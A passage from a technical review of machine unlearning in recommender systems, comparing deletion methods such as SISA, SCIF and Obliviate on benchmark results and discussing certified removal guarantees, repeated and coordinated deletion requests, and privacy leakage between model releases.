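| Methods | SISA, RecEraser, UltraRE, SCIF | SISA, a simplified RecEraser, IFRU, RRL, *Obliviate* | Seven approximate methods |
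| Forget set | Everything from 5% of users | Fake clicks added to the histories of 20% of users | Sensitive items (0.01% of interactions) or spam (equal to 1% of the training data) |
| Requests | One | One | Many in a row, each covering one customer or 256 spam accounts |

ERASE tests SCIF, three influence-based methods for graph models (GIF, CEU and IDEA) and three general methods from the unlearning competition that Triantafillou and colleagues describe. The general methods are Fanchuan, which trains the model towards uninformative predictions for the deleted examples, Kookmin, which resets some parameters, and Seif, which adds random noise. All three then fine-tune the model on part of the retain set.

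### Why the speeds disagree

On MovieLens-1M, the sharded methods in CURE4Rec had to retrain all ten submodels, because the 302 deleted users were almost certainly spread over every shard. They still finished sooner than full retraining because Chen and colleagues trained the submodels in parallel. For matrix factorisation with BPR, SISA took 1,265 seconds and full retraining took 9,461.

The *Obliviate* experiments used four shards and deleted data from about 1,200 MovieLens-1M users, so every shard needed retraining there too. SISA and retraining an ordinary model each took 534 seconds, and the simplified RecEraser took 509. These times suggest that the shards trained one after another. Neither study measured the saving that sharding was designed for, which comes from retraining only one shard.

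The time for full retraining varies even more. For the same type of model on MovieLens-1M, it took 330 minutes in the original RecEraser paper, 158 in CURE4Rec and 9 in *Obliviate*. CURE4Rec allowed up to 500 passes through the data in batches of 512 examples, whereas *Obliviate* used 50 passes in batches of 2,048, and the hardware also differed. *Obliviate* deleted its forget set in 20 seconds, which is 27 times faster than its own retraining but would be 470 times faster than CURE4Rec's.

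SCIF's speed advantage over retraining also depends on the number of users per request. In CURE4Rec, a request covering 302 users took SCIF 860 seconds, or about 3 seconds per user, which was 11 times faster than retraining. In ERASE, which used a larger MovieLens collection, a request covering one user took 7 seconds, about 900 times faster than retraining.

SCIF's times in CURE4Rec warrant some caution. In all 27 combinations of data, model and type of user, SCIF took between 67% and 72% of SISA's time, a surprisingly narrow range for such different procedures. CURE4Rec also states that SCIF is slower for users with many interactions, but the times it reports are shortest for those users. Several of the researchers behind CURE4Rec had also developed UltraRE and SCIF.

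### Recommendation quality after deletion

The next table shows CURE4Rec's results on MovieLens-1M after deleting random users. WMF is a form of matrix factorisation that treats every empty cell as weak evidence of dislike.

| | NDCG@20, WMF | NDCG@20, BPR | Seconds, WMF | Seconds, BPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.212 | 0.232 | 8,693 | 9,461 |
| SISA | 0.164 | 0.153 | 1,256 | 1,265 |
| RecEraser | 0.180 | 0.166 | 1,654 | 1,660 |
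| UltraRE | 0.189 | 0.186 | 1,595 | 1,550 |
| SCIF | 0.192 | 0.216 | 862 | 860 |

In CURE4Rec's tests, SISA loses 23% to 34% of the retrained model's score, UltraRE 11% to 20%, and SCIF 7% to 10%. The ranking is plausible, because SCIF keeps one model trained on everybody's data. The exact sizes of the losses are less certain, since CURE4Rec reports no error bars, and on the smaller MovieLens-100K a retrained WMF model scored from 0.287 to 0.319 depending on which 5% of users had left. The Amazon music results for WMF and BPR are unusable, because one table gives a retrained WMF model a score of 0.025 and another gives it 0.357.

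Chen and colleagues also varied the kind of user who leaves. They scored each user by multiplying the number of items the user chose by the average popularity of those items. In the three-film example, Ana scores 2 × 1.5 = 3 and Cleo scores 1. The highest-scoring users are "core" users and the lowest-scoring are "edge" users. With WMF on MovieLens-100K, SCIF scored 22% below retraining after removing core users and 6% below after removing edge users. A core user's data affect many embeddings, so errors in the estimate do more damage.

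Sharding also changes which users get good recommendations. CURE4Rec compares the most active 5% of the remaining users with the rest, and all three sharded methods shifted quality towards the active group. The shift was larger for RecEraser and UltraRE because they group similar users. On MovieLens-1M, SISA's random split put between 21 and 38 of the 286 most active users in each shard, while UltraRE put 187 of them in a single shard. That shard had as many users as the others but far more data, so it probably also took the longest to retrain. With WMF on MovieLens-1M, SCIF instead left a smaller gap between the two groups than retraining did, at 0.031 compared with 0.051. A smaller gap may be welcome, but it still means that SCIF's model differs from the retrained one.

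### How much damage does *Obliviate* repair?

Deleting real clicks can make recommendations worse even if unlearning works perfectly, because the model loses useful evidence. The *Obliviate* experiments avoid this problem by adding fake clicks before training and deleting them afterwards. Each chosen user gets 80% as many fake clicks as real ones, on items that a trained model predicts they will dislike. If unlearning works, recall should rise to the level of a model trained without the fake clicks.

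On MovieLens-1M with matrix factorisation, *Obliviate* raised recall@20 from 0.1890 to 0.1932. Retraining reached 0.2023, so *Obliviate* closed about a third of the gap. The table gives the same calculation for the other tests and for RRL, which started from the same models and pushes deleted items down the ranking.

| Data and model | Recall@20 with fake clicks | Retrained | *Obliviate* | Gap closed by *Obliviate* | Gap closed by RRL |
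|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 0.1890 | 0.2023 | 0.1932 | 32% | 5% |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 0.2306 | 0.2429 | 0.2332 | 21% | 12% |
| Amazon Fashion, BPR | 0.0218 | 0.0226 | 0.0232 | 175% | 100% |
| Amazon Fashion, LightGCN | 0.0215 | 0.0242 | 0.0221 | 22% | 11% |
| Yelp, BPR | 0.0319 | 0.0361 | 0.0331 | 29% | 7% |
| Yelp, LightGCN | 0.0514 | 0.0559 | 0.0530 | 36% | 13% |

The third row is a weak test because the fake clicks had barely lowered recall there. In the other five rows, *Obliviate* beats RRL but recovers only about a third of the lost recall or less.

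The abstract of *Obliviate* describes this as a high level of forgetting with "minimal loss in recommendation quality". On MovieLens-1M with matrix factorisation, recall is 4.5% below that of the retrained model. The introduction also claims relative utility gains of up to 9%, but these are the corrected model's gains over the one that still contains the fake clicks. The paper's claim that the method is up to three times faster than "strong retraining-based baselines" is puzzling, because retraining took 6 to 49 times as long as the method. A factor of about three matches the comparison with IFRU, which does not retrain.

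The simplified RecEraser in these experiments assigns users to blocks at random and has no learned combiner. It therefore lacks the two features that distinguish RecEraser from SISA, and its poor recall is not good evidence against the original method.

### What the tests for removal found

For WMF on MovieLens-100K, the accuracy of CURE4Rec's membership test was 0.722 before deletion and about 0.54 after retraining. After SCIF, it was 0.563 for random users and 0.601 for edge users, who have few interactions and obscure tastes. By this test, SCIF removes edge users' data least well. Across WMF and BPR on both MovieLens collections, it closed only 57% to 65% of the gap to retraining for edge users, compared with 84% to 88% for core and random users. CURE4Rec did not run the test on the sharded methods because it treated all three as exact. Testing RecEraser and UltraRE would have been useful,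 since both keep a partition that the deleted data helped to shape.

*Obliviate* introduces the demotion rate, which is how often a deleted item scores below an item the user never chose. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M, its method raised this rate from 6% to 36%, compared with 32% for RRL and 30% for IFRU. The paper presents this as strong forgetting but gives no rate for a retrained model. The fake clicks were on items the users were expected to dislike, so a model trained without those clicks should rank the items below a random alternative more than half the time. A rate of 36% suggests that much of the clicks' influence remains, which agrees with the recall results.

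The next table gives ERASE's RelItems@20 for sensitive items, in percentage points, for the model with the best recommendations on each data set. A positive number means that fewer customers see these items than after retraining.

| Data and model | SCIF | Fanchuan | Kookmin | Seif | CEU | GIF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunnhumby (shopping), Sets2Sets | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −6.3 | – | – | – |
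| Instacart (groceries), DNNTSP | −45.0 | −37.0 | −37.4 | −22.7 | −38.9 | diverged | −52.1 |
| 30music, SR-GNN | −9.1 | −3.5 | −13.4 | −9.6 | −2.3 | diverged | diverged |
| Books, SR-GNN | −5.2 | −19.3 | +5.2 | −2.3 | −21.8 | diverged | +14.2 |
| MovieLens, BPR | −0.9 | −1.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | – | – | – |
| Food, SGL | +4.3 | +0.3 | +2.1 | −2.6 | +3.7 | +18.3 | diverged |

A dash means the method works only on graph models. "Diverged" means the calculation became unstable and produced no usable model. Including the spam tests, GIF diverged in four of the six settings where it applies and IDEA in three. Both methods approximate the inverse Hessian, and this approximation can fail when some directions have almost no curvature.

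The highest scores in this table came from models that had lost most of their accuracy. IDEA's +14.2 on Books came from a model with an NDCG@20 of almost zero, compared with 4.12% for the retrained model. GIF's +18.3 on Food came from one with 0.13%, compared with 1.08% after retraining. Such models may recommend fewer sensitive items simply because their recommendations have little to do with the customer.

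On Instacart, SCIF's recommendations were only 6% worse than the retrained model's, but 82% of the customers still saw a sensitive product in their top 20, compared with 37% after retraining. Lubitzsch and colleagues do not give the share before deletion, so it is unclear whether SCIF reduced it at all. A few entries in the detailed results look like mistakes. For one model on 30music, three methods have exactly the same rate of sensitive recommendations, 12.40% with a margin of 3.10, although two of them had ruined the model and one had left it intact.

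### Repeated deletion

The spam tests show more clearly what happens after many requests. ERASE reports the percentage by which the corrected model's NDCG@20 is above or below the retrained model's. It does not list this score for leaving the original model unchanged, but its detailed results include that model, so the score can be calculated.

| Data and model | Unchanged model | SCIF | Fanchuan | Kookmin | Seif |
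|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunnhumby, Sets2Sets | +5.1 | +5.1 | +9.9 | +4.9 | +2.7 |
| TaFeng (groceries), DNNTSP | −0.7 | −1.2 | −7.1 | −2.1 | −11.6 |
| RSC15 (online shopping), SR-GNN | −2.0 | 0.0 | −22.8 | −20.5 | −99.9 |
| NowP (music), NARM | −5.4 | −4.6 | −17.0 | −34.7 | −23.3 |

The spam did little or no harm on Dunnhumby and TaFeng, so there was not much to repair. On the other two data sets, the unlearning methods Fanchuan, Kookmin and Seif did more damage than the spam. An operator using these methods would have been better off leaving the fake clicks in the model until the next retraining.

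Attention-based models, which weigh some past items more than others, and recurrent models, which read a history one item at a time, degraded most. On RSC15, repeated use of Kookmin cut the NDCG@20 of the attention-based SASRec from 34.8% to 2.8% and that of the recurrent GRU4Rec from 39.9% to 15.9%. On TaFeng, where there were few batches, Kookmin caused only a small loss in the attention-based Sets2Sets. Lubitzsch and colleagues suggest that Kookmin's resets also damage the embeddings of popular items, which spammers mix in with the products they promote. Seif probably degrades models because it adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 at every request. Without enough fine-tuning in between, the noise from a hundred requests would add up to a standard deviation of 6.

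SCIF held up best. It never diverged, and on RSC15 it restored at least 95% of the lost quality in all four models tested. That is why Lubitzsch and colleagues call it the most consistent method across tasks. There are three reasons not to rely on this result too heavily:

- On NowP, SCIF restored only 4% to 22% of the lost quality. Its score of −4.6 looks respectable because the spam had cost only 5.4% to begin with.
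- When it removed sensitive items from Books, its NDCG@20 was 68% to 96% below that of the retrained models. The main results for sensitive items do not show this because they count only sensitive recommendations.
- SCIF worked on spam in large batches. In a smaller test on RSC15, NDCG@20 was 33.6% when SCIF removed 256 accounts at a time and 1.6% when it removed them one by one.

ERASE's researchers also tuned the methods' settings partly on RSC15 and Food, two of the data sets where SCIF did best.

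The retrained models are not always a sound reference either. On Food, LightGCN's NDCG@20 was 0.89% after retraining but 1.46% after SCIF, and it is hard to see how removing 0.01% of the interactions could produce such an improvement. Lubitzsch and colleagues suspect that their limit of one day per training run stopped some retraining too soon. That could explain similar results on MovieLens, where retraining LightGCN took over 22 hours, but probably not the result on Food, where it took less than six. A corrected model's higher score than an undertrained model's is not evidence that it forgot anything.

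### Which methods are fast enough?

Lubitzsch and colleagues consider a method ready for use if it is at least a thousand times faster than retraining and its removal score is no more than 1% worse. They conclude that most methods fall short. In the published averages for the best model on each data set, nine of the 58 combinations of method and setting meet both conditions.

Six of those nine give recommendations more than 1% worse than the retrained model's. One of the six is Seif on MovieLens, which is fast and shows no sensitive films but has an NDCG@20 of 0.2%. The other three are Kookmin on Food, IDEA on TaFeng and SCIF on RSC15. IDEA's success is doubtful because the unchanged model did about as well on TaFeng. SCIF was far from the speed target on the largest data set, NowP, where a single batch took 129 minutes with NARM, so ten batches would take as long as retraining.

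Sharded methods could not come close to a thousandfold speedup with ten shards, even when a request touches only one shard. This is why Lubitzsch and colleagues had already excluded RecEraser and UltraRE from their 2025 proposal. The running time of those methods grows with the training set, while the chosen approximate methods take time proportional to the size of the forget set. Excluding sharded methods makes sense for urgent requests, but it means that no large benchmark has tested them on small requests, where they should do best. It also removes a useful control, since random shards give an exact result that the approximate methods could be judged against.

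### Simple models as an alternative

ERASE's nine models include no neighbourhood models, but its appendix reports scores for some as baselines. An operator can delete data exactly, or almost exactly, from a neighbourhood model. The table compares the NDCG@20 of these baselines, in per cent, with that of the best neural model after retraining and after SCIF removed sensitive items. The neighbourhood models were trained on the full data and tested on a slightly different test set, so small differences in score mean little.

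| Data | Neighbourhood model | Neural model, retrained | Neural model after SCIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.6 |
| Dunnhumby | 3.9 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| 30music | 5.7 | 16.9 | 16.6 |
| Books | 1.8 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| MovieLens | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Food | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The retrained neural model scores highest on every dataset, by a little on MovieLens and by a factor of three on 30music. After approximate deletion, the ranking changes on Books and MovieLens. On Dunnhumby, a baseline that mostly repeats each customer's frequent purchases scored 8.8%, twice the neural model's score after SCIF. The baseline consists of counts, so data can be deleted from it exactly by subtraction. A shop with similar data could use it to get both exact deletion and better recommendations, but a music service that did the same would get much worse recommendations.

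### The main families of methods

The following table combines these results with those from earlier sections. The percentages apply to the data sets tested and could be quite different on other data.

| Family | Cost of a request | Utility compared with retraining | Evidence of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining from scratch | A share of one full run, plus the wait | The reference | Exact |
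| Random shards (SISA) | One submodel for one account, all of them for a large batch | 23% to 34% lower on MovieLens-1M | Exact if the split and the combiner ignore user data |
| Clustered shards (RecEraser, UltraRE) | As for random shards, plus any refitting of the combiner | 11% to 28% lower on MovieLens-1M | Submodels retrained, but the partition still reflects deleted data; no membership test in CURE4Rec |
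| Counts, neighbours and linear models | Usually milliseconds to seconds per interaction | For neighbourhood models, 5% to 66% below the best neural model in ERASE | Exact for most; an auditor can rebuild the model and compare |
| Influence functions (SCIF, IFRU, GIF) | Seconds per user on small data, up to hours per batch on the largest | From equal to almost total loss | No proved limit for these models; SCIF closes 57% to 88% of the membership gap on MovieLens |
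| Demoting deleted items (RRL, *Obliviate*) | 12 to 57 seconds for 20% of users | Mostly 5% to 36% of the lost recall restored | Deleted items rank lower, but with no retrained model for comparison |
| Noise or resets with fine-tuning (Seif, Kookmin) | Seconds to half an hour per batch | Sometimes close after a few requests, often very poor after many | No proved limit; only counts of recommendations and quality scores |
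| Certified methods for graph models (CEU, IDEA) | Seconds to minutes | Unstable; IDEA diverged in three of six settings | Proofs for simpler models, which do not carry over to these |

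## What happens to the guarantees when requests keep arriving?

Most of the guarantees described so far apply to one deletion from a freshly trained model. On a live service, another request soon follows, and the operator applies it to an already corrected model. Lubitzsch and colleagues found that repeated corrections often damage recommendations. Repeated corrections can also weaken the guarantee even when the recommendations stay good, because each one may leave behind a little of the deleted data's influence.

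Errors can add up over successive removals, even in a model that only estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Removing the 10 using the curvature of all four numbers lowered the estimate from 4 to 2.5, but the mean of the remaining numbers was 2. Suppose the operator then removes the 3 in the same way. Its gradient at 2.5 is −0.5, and dividing by 3, the curvature of the three numbers before this removal, gives a correction of −0.17. The estimate falls to 2.33, but the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the error has grown from 0.5 to 0.83.

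That correction used only the gradient of the deleted number, so it did not reduce the error left over from the 10. The operator could use the gradients of the retained numbers instead. At the estimate of 2.5, they add up to 2, which gives a correction of −0.67 and a new estimate of 1.83, with an error of 0.33. This removes part of the old error at every request, but the operator must process the whole retain set each time.

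### A budget for deletions

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, by Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, presents a method that keeps a running total of the possible error and retrains the model when the total gets too high. It corrects the model with the second-order step described earlier. Afterwards, the gradient of the retained loss is usually not quite zero, and even a tiny remainder may reveal information about the deleted record. To mask this remainder, the operator adds b·θ to the loss during training, where b is a list of random numbers with standard deviation σ. An observer who finds a small gradient in the corrected model then cannot tell whether it comes from b or from an imperfect deletion.

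The noise can hide a total remainder of at most

σε/√(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, a σ of 4.4 gives a budget of about 1. If each deletion uses 0.02 of it, the budget runs out after 50 deletions, and the operator has to retrain with new noise. At the illustrative rate of 250 account deletions a week, a shop would reach that point in less than a day and a half. The total used grows linearly with the number of deletions because each correction deals only with the newly deleted record, as in the example of the mean.

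More noise gives a larger budget but a less accurate model. Guo and colleagues tested this on a million scene photographs, using logistic regression on features from a network trained on other images. Allowing more than 10,000 removals before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

Some deletions use more of the budget than others. In a test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped digits changed the model most, so removing them used more of the budget than removing typical ones. In a recommender, deleting users with obscure tastes would probably use more too. Batch deletions also use more, because the worst-case error grows with the square of the batch size. Deleting ten records together can use about 100 times as much budget as deleting one, whereas ten single deletions use ten times as much. This bound applies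 only to convex (bowl-shaped) losses, so it does not conflict with ERASE, where SCIF did better on large batches than on single accounts.

For a quadratic loss, the second-order step is exact and uses no budget. EASE has such a loss, so, rounding errors aside, its operator can keep deleting data indefinitely. For other losses, one step may not be enough. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) examines models whose parameter count grows with the amount of data. In these models, hiding the error of one step takes so much noise that it damages the rest of the model, even when only one record is deleted. A second step greatly reduces the noise needed. Recommenders can also have more parameters than interactions, as the Gowalla model does.

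### Repairing old errors at each request

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) does not use a budget. After each request, the operator starts from the previous model, takes some ordinary gradient steps on the retain set, adds random noise and publishes the result. Because the steps use the gradient of the retained data, they shrink errors left from earlier requests as well as the new one. The method works best for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. For these losses, each step removes at least a fixed share of the distance to the minimum.

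The amount of work each request takes depends on which version of the model the correction starts from. If the operator keeps a private copy from before it added the noise and starts each correction there, every request takes the same number of steps. However, that copy may still contain the traces that the noise was meant to hide.

Without the private copy, the next correction has to start from the published model and also undo the noise added to it. The guarantee must hold for the whole sequence of requests, and an unusually large draw of noise becomes more likely as the sequence grows. The largest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million about 4.9. The number of steps therefore has to rise, though no faster than the logarithm of the number of requests. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex,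 Neel and colleagues found no useful way to avoid keeping the private copy.

*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) argues that hidden copies are unsafe even if nobody steals them. It constructs a procedure that satisfies its ε at every release but eventually reveals a deleted record, because the hidden state leaks a little each time. Suppose each release gives an observer a 55% chance of guessing correctly between two possible records. One guess is barely better than chance, but the majority of 1,000 independent guesses would be right about 99.9% of the time. The running averages that *Obliviate* reuses are a hidden state of this kind.

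### Two reference models

Certified removal and Descent-to-Delete both compare the corrected model with one retrained without any of the data deleted so far. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) call this the cumulative-deletion reference. They propose a counterfactual reference instead, the model that the same history would have produced if only the group now being deleted had never taken part.

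| Current request | Cumulative reference | Counterfactual reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Train without Ana | Train without Ana, then process an empty request |
| Ben | Train without Ana and Ben | Train without Ben, delete Ana, then process an empty request |
| Cleo | Train without all three | Train without Cleo, delete Ana, delete Ben, then process an empty request |

The actual and counterfactual histories always differ by one group's data. With the cumulative reference, by contrast, the gap after 10,000 departures is 10,000 people's data, and hiding that gap takes more noise or work as more people leave. Benarroch and colleagues also object that the cumulative reference can give the first person to leave a better guarantee than later ones, which makes no sense if their decisions are unrelated.

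CoSU takes a fixed number of noisy gradient steps on the retain set after each request. The steps bring the actual and counterfactual models closer together, and the noise hides the remaining gap. Some noise from earlier requests remains and helps hide that gap. In the main experiment, 51 steps shrank the gap to about 36% of its original size, and five steps shrank it to about 91%, so an operator that takes fewer steps needs more noise.

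The loss of quality stays bounded because each round of steps also shrinks the errors from earlier rounds. If every request halved the old error and added 0.02, the total would level off at 0.04. Under certified removal, the same 0.02 per request would add up to 1 after 50 requests.

The proof relies on six assumptions:

- The operator fixes the procedure without looking at the data, and adapts it only to public facts such as the number and size of requests.
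- No request depends on a model released earlier.
- Between requests, the operator keeps no hidden state that deleted data has influenced.
- The operator withdraws each model when it publishes the next.
- Nobody's presence in the data affects anyone else's request.
- The loss is smooth and strongly convex, and there is a known limit on how strongly one record can pull on the parameters.

### The test on handwritten digits

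Benarroch and colleagues tested CoSU on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters labelled by writer. They used 279,306 images of digits from 2,480 people and trained a logistic regression on features from a fixed network. They then deleted the data of 100 writers, one after another, with ε = 0.5 for each deletion. Accuracy was 88.4% before the first request.

| Method | Steps per request | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
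|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 200 | 88.3% (after the last request) | – |
| CoSU | 51 | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| CoSU | 15 | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| CoSU | 5 | 81.0% | 77.4% |
| Differentially private training, no correction | 0 | 76.6% | 76.6% |

A better version of private training, which kept at most 34 images per writer, reached 79.6%. CoSU with 51 steps loses one percentage point and takes a quarter of the work of retraining for each request. As in the grocery experiment, though, retraining once for the whole batch would take less work. It would need 200 steps, while CoSU needs 5,100 at 51 steps per request, or 500 at five steps per request.

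Another experiment deleted 50 images one at a time. CoSU needed five steps per image. Descent-to-Delete without a private copy needed 339 steps for the first image and 344 for the fiftieth, so its workload started high but barely grew. Langevin Unlearning, a related method that also uses noisy gradient steps, needed one step for each of the first two images, but its workload then grew by 474 steps per request and soon exceeded that of retraining. All three kept accuracy at about 88.5%. CoSU certifies against a different reference from the other two, so this experiment compares their workloads but not the protection they give.

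### What the counterfactual guarantee leaves out

Under the counterfactual reference, each deleted group gets its own certificate, and later requests do not weaken it. But the certificates do not combine into a guarantee about everyone who has left. For example, Cleo's certificate guarantees that the model would look much the same if she had never joined, but no certificate guarantees that it looks like a model trained without Ana, Ben and Cleo together.

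This matters most when one person makes several requests. Benarroch and colleagues split one user's data into several deletions, certified each as if it were independent, and then tried to detect whether the user had ever been in the data. Under the certificate, their measure of detectability should not exceed 0.30. It was 0.15 when the user was deleted in one request, but rose to 0.36, 0.56 and 0.91 when the deletion was split into two, four and eight requests. The test user was deliberately extreme, with data made up of 16 copies of a wrongly labelled image. For an ordinary user, the measure never exceeded 0.14.

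People who use a delete button to remove items from their viewing history make this kind of split request. An operator could treat all requests from one account as a block and certify them jointly, but joint certificates need more noise. For a long series of equal requests that all belong together, the published formula implies about 1.6 times as much noise with 51 steps per request, and more than ten times as much with five steps. The operator also has to know which requests belong together, which is easy for one account but hard for a group of friends who leave after reading the same news story.

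### When people react to the model

People may ask for deletion because of what a model seems to have learned about them. Their requests then depend on the model, but the guarantee for sharded training (SISA) assumes that requests don't. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that the method can fail to meet its guarantee under such requests, so the problem is not only a gap in the proof.

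In one example, a data set contains two copies of every record, and the operator assigns the copies at random to three shards. Each shard's submodel is a lookup table that gives the right answer for records in its shard and no answer for the rest. The service takes a majority vote, so it is right only when a record's copies are in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. Everyone whose record it gets right then asks for deletion. For the records that remain, both copies are in the same shard, so after the deletions the service gets every one of them wrong. Retraining from scratch would randomly assign the remaining copies to shards again, and the service would get about two thirds of those records right.

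A weaker version of this could happen in a recommender with random shards. Users who share a shard with similar people may get unusually accurate recommendations, find them intrusive and leave. The remaining users in each shard would be less similar to each other than after a fresh random split. Anyone who could detect the difference would know that the operator had not retrained from scratch and would learn something about why people had left.

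Gupta and colleagues tested the problem on three image datasets. They published all the submodels, guessed each image's shard from which submodel was most confident about it, and requested deletion of the images that seemed to belong to half of the shards. They then checked whether the submodels for those shards had become less accurate than the others. This would happen half the time on average after full retraining, but it happened significantly more often with SISA.

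Their remedy applies differential privacy in an unusual way, to protect the random assignment to shards instead of the training data. The service adds randomness to the vote so that its answers reveal very little about who is in which shard. People who react to those answers then cannot react much to the assignment either. Every answer reveals a little, though, so the operator has to count answers and retrain everything with new shards when their number exceeds

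ε²/(8ε′² ln(1/δ)),

where ε′ is the privacy loss from one answer and ε the total allowed. With ε = 0.5, ε′ = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, that is about 2,260 answers. A recommender with millions of users could produce that many in moments. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their constants will not give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. In their experiments, however, much less noise than the theorem requires was enough to stop the attack, with only a modest loss of accuracy.

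Counting models avoid this problem because they involve no random assignment, and retraining from scratch avoids it by making new random choices each time. Chourasia and Shah argue that even these methods can reveal a deleted record when people react to the model. Suppose the data are either −2, −1 and 2 or −2, 1 and 2, and the model is their sum, which is −1 or 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves, and otherwise everyone with a positive number leaves. The new sum is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. Someone who knows how people react can tell from the new sum alone whether the deleted record was −1 or 1, even though the operator deleted it perfectly.

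Other people's reactions to a record can reveal it even after it is deleted. For example, a leak might identify one member of a support group, and the other members might then leave. Their absence from the next model could reveal that person's membership. Chourasia and Shah prove that, to prevent this, the operator must also limit what each model reveals about the people who remain. Their method does so with noisy gradient steps and no hidden state, but its guarantee weakens by a fixed amount with every release that people can react to. If the deletion and each release both add 0.1 to their measure of privacy loss, a year of weekly releases brings the total to 5.3, which is a very weak guarantee.

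### When people leave together

In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) ask how much damage people can do to a model by choosing what to delete. They distinguish adaptive requesters, who respond to changes in the model, from fixed requesters, who choose the order of their requests at the start. They also distinguish collective requesters, who know the whole training set and can coordinate, from individual requesters, who know only their own data and what the models reveal.

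The paper's theoretical section uses a simple model that memorises the right label for each subgroup of the population. Requesters can harm it only by deleting every record of a subgroup, and they have a limited number of deletions. Suppose there are two subgroups of roughly equal size, and the limit is enough to delete one of average size. Each subgroup then has about a one-half chance of being small enough to delete. A collective can see which subgroup is smaller, so it succeeds three quarters of the time, failing only when both are too large. Individuals have to guess and succeed half the time, so coordination multiplies the expected damage by 1.5.

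| Comparison of the best strategies | Ratio of damage |
|---|---|
| Collective against individual | At least 1.5 |
| Adaptive against fixed, for individuals | At least 1.06 |
| Adaptive against fixed, for a collective | 1, if the operator retrains from scratch |

Retraining depends only on which records are left, so a collective of users can work out in advance which deletions serve it best and gains nothing from watching the model.

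Cianfarani and Cohen also trained image classifiers on 25,000 pictures and deleted 9,000 of them in nine batches, retraining each time. Accuracy was 83.2% after random deletions and 81.6% when they deleted pictures in order of their value to the model, as estimated at the start. It fell to 62.7% when they updated those estimates as the deletions went on.

This large effect is consistent with the theorem that a collective gains nothing from adapting, because the theorem concerns the best possible strategies. Ranking pictures by their initial value is not one of them, since it ignores that a picture becomes more valuable once similar pictures are removed. A collective with the full training set could simulate the recalculations beforehand and submit the whole list at once, so hiding the intermediate models would not be enough to protect an operator.

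The same deletions did much less harm with SCRUB, an approximate method that trains the corrected model to imitate the original on the retained pictures. This is not necessarily an advantage. If retraining without the deleted pictures makes a model much worse, a corrected model that stays accurate may still be using what it learned from them.

People can also delete their data to put pressure on a company. *Data Leverage* (2020) calls this a data strike and distinguishes withholding future data from deleting past data. It notes that power users have disproportionate influence, so organisers might recruit them first. According to Cianfarani and Cohen, Vincent and colleagues had simulated data strikes against recommenders using simple assumptions about who takes part. Those simulations measured the effect on recommendations and did not test an unlearning guarantee. The worst-case results for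 images do not show how much damage a well-planned strike could do to a recommender.

Users can also coordinate changes to their data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies people who reorder their playlists to promote particular songs. If they later deleted those playlists together, the operator would receive a group of related requests, which a random forget set does not represent.

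The effect of a strike would depend on the unlearning method. UltraRE put most of the highly active MovieLens users in one shard. If they left together, the operator would have to retrain only one submodel, but that submodel would lose most of its best data. With CoSU, the strikers would have to count as one group. In a version of the FEMNIST test where related writers left together, accuracy with 51 steps averaged 86% or more, but fell briefly to about 75% after the largest departures.

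### Comparing two releases

A guarantee that the new model resembles a retrained one limits what someone can learn about the deleted data from the new model alone. It does not cover someone who also has the old model. Exact deletion can make the difference between the two models very informative, because that difference comes from the deleted data. For example, if a total falls from 250 to 243 after one person leaves, that person's number was 7.

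The same reasoning applies to trained models. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, recovered deleted records almost perfectly using the versions of a linear regression model from before and after an update. The original models were simple enough that they might not have seemed a privacy risk. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) reports that classifiers based on the single nearest neighbour can completely reveal a deleted record, even to someone who can only query them. Both kinds of model are closely related to the recommenders that are easiest to correct exactly.

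Neural recommenders may reveal less about deletions when the operator retrains them, because random variation between training runs could easily hide the effect of removing a single click. An approximate method that changes only a few embeddings lacks this protection. If SCIF corrects only the embeddings of the users who asked for deletion, anyone with the parameters from before and after the update can identify those users.

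People whose records remain in the data set can also lose privacy. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, prove that for certain tasks, someone who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the entire data set by requesting that those records be deleted, even if the operator retrains perfectly. They propose a definition that protects the remaining records and still allows basic operations such as sums. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports experiments in which unlearning made retained data easier to identify, and access to both the original and unlearned models increased the risk.

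An operator can reduce the leakage by publishing less. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) reports that differential privacy reduced leakage in experiments, as did releasing only a classifier's final answer without its confidence. A recommender could similarly show the list but not the scores. Deleting many accounts in one update also mixes their effects, although that protects Ana less if an observer knows the other deleted users' activity. Benarroch and colleagues assume that the old model is withdrawn, but this works only if nobody has kept its recommendations.

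### Which results cover neural recommenders?

Most of the proofs need a loss with a single lowest point, which matrix factorisation and LightGCN do not have.

| Result | Requests it allows | Does it cover neural recommenders? |
|---|---|---|
| Certified removal | A limited number before retraining | Only a final linear layer, on features from a network that is public or differentially private |
| Descent-to-Delete | Long sequences | No, convex losses only |
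| CoSU | Long sequences of independent requests | No, smooth and strongly convex losses only |
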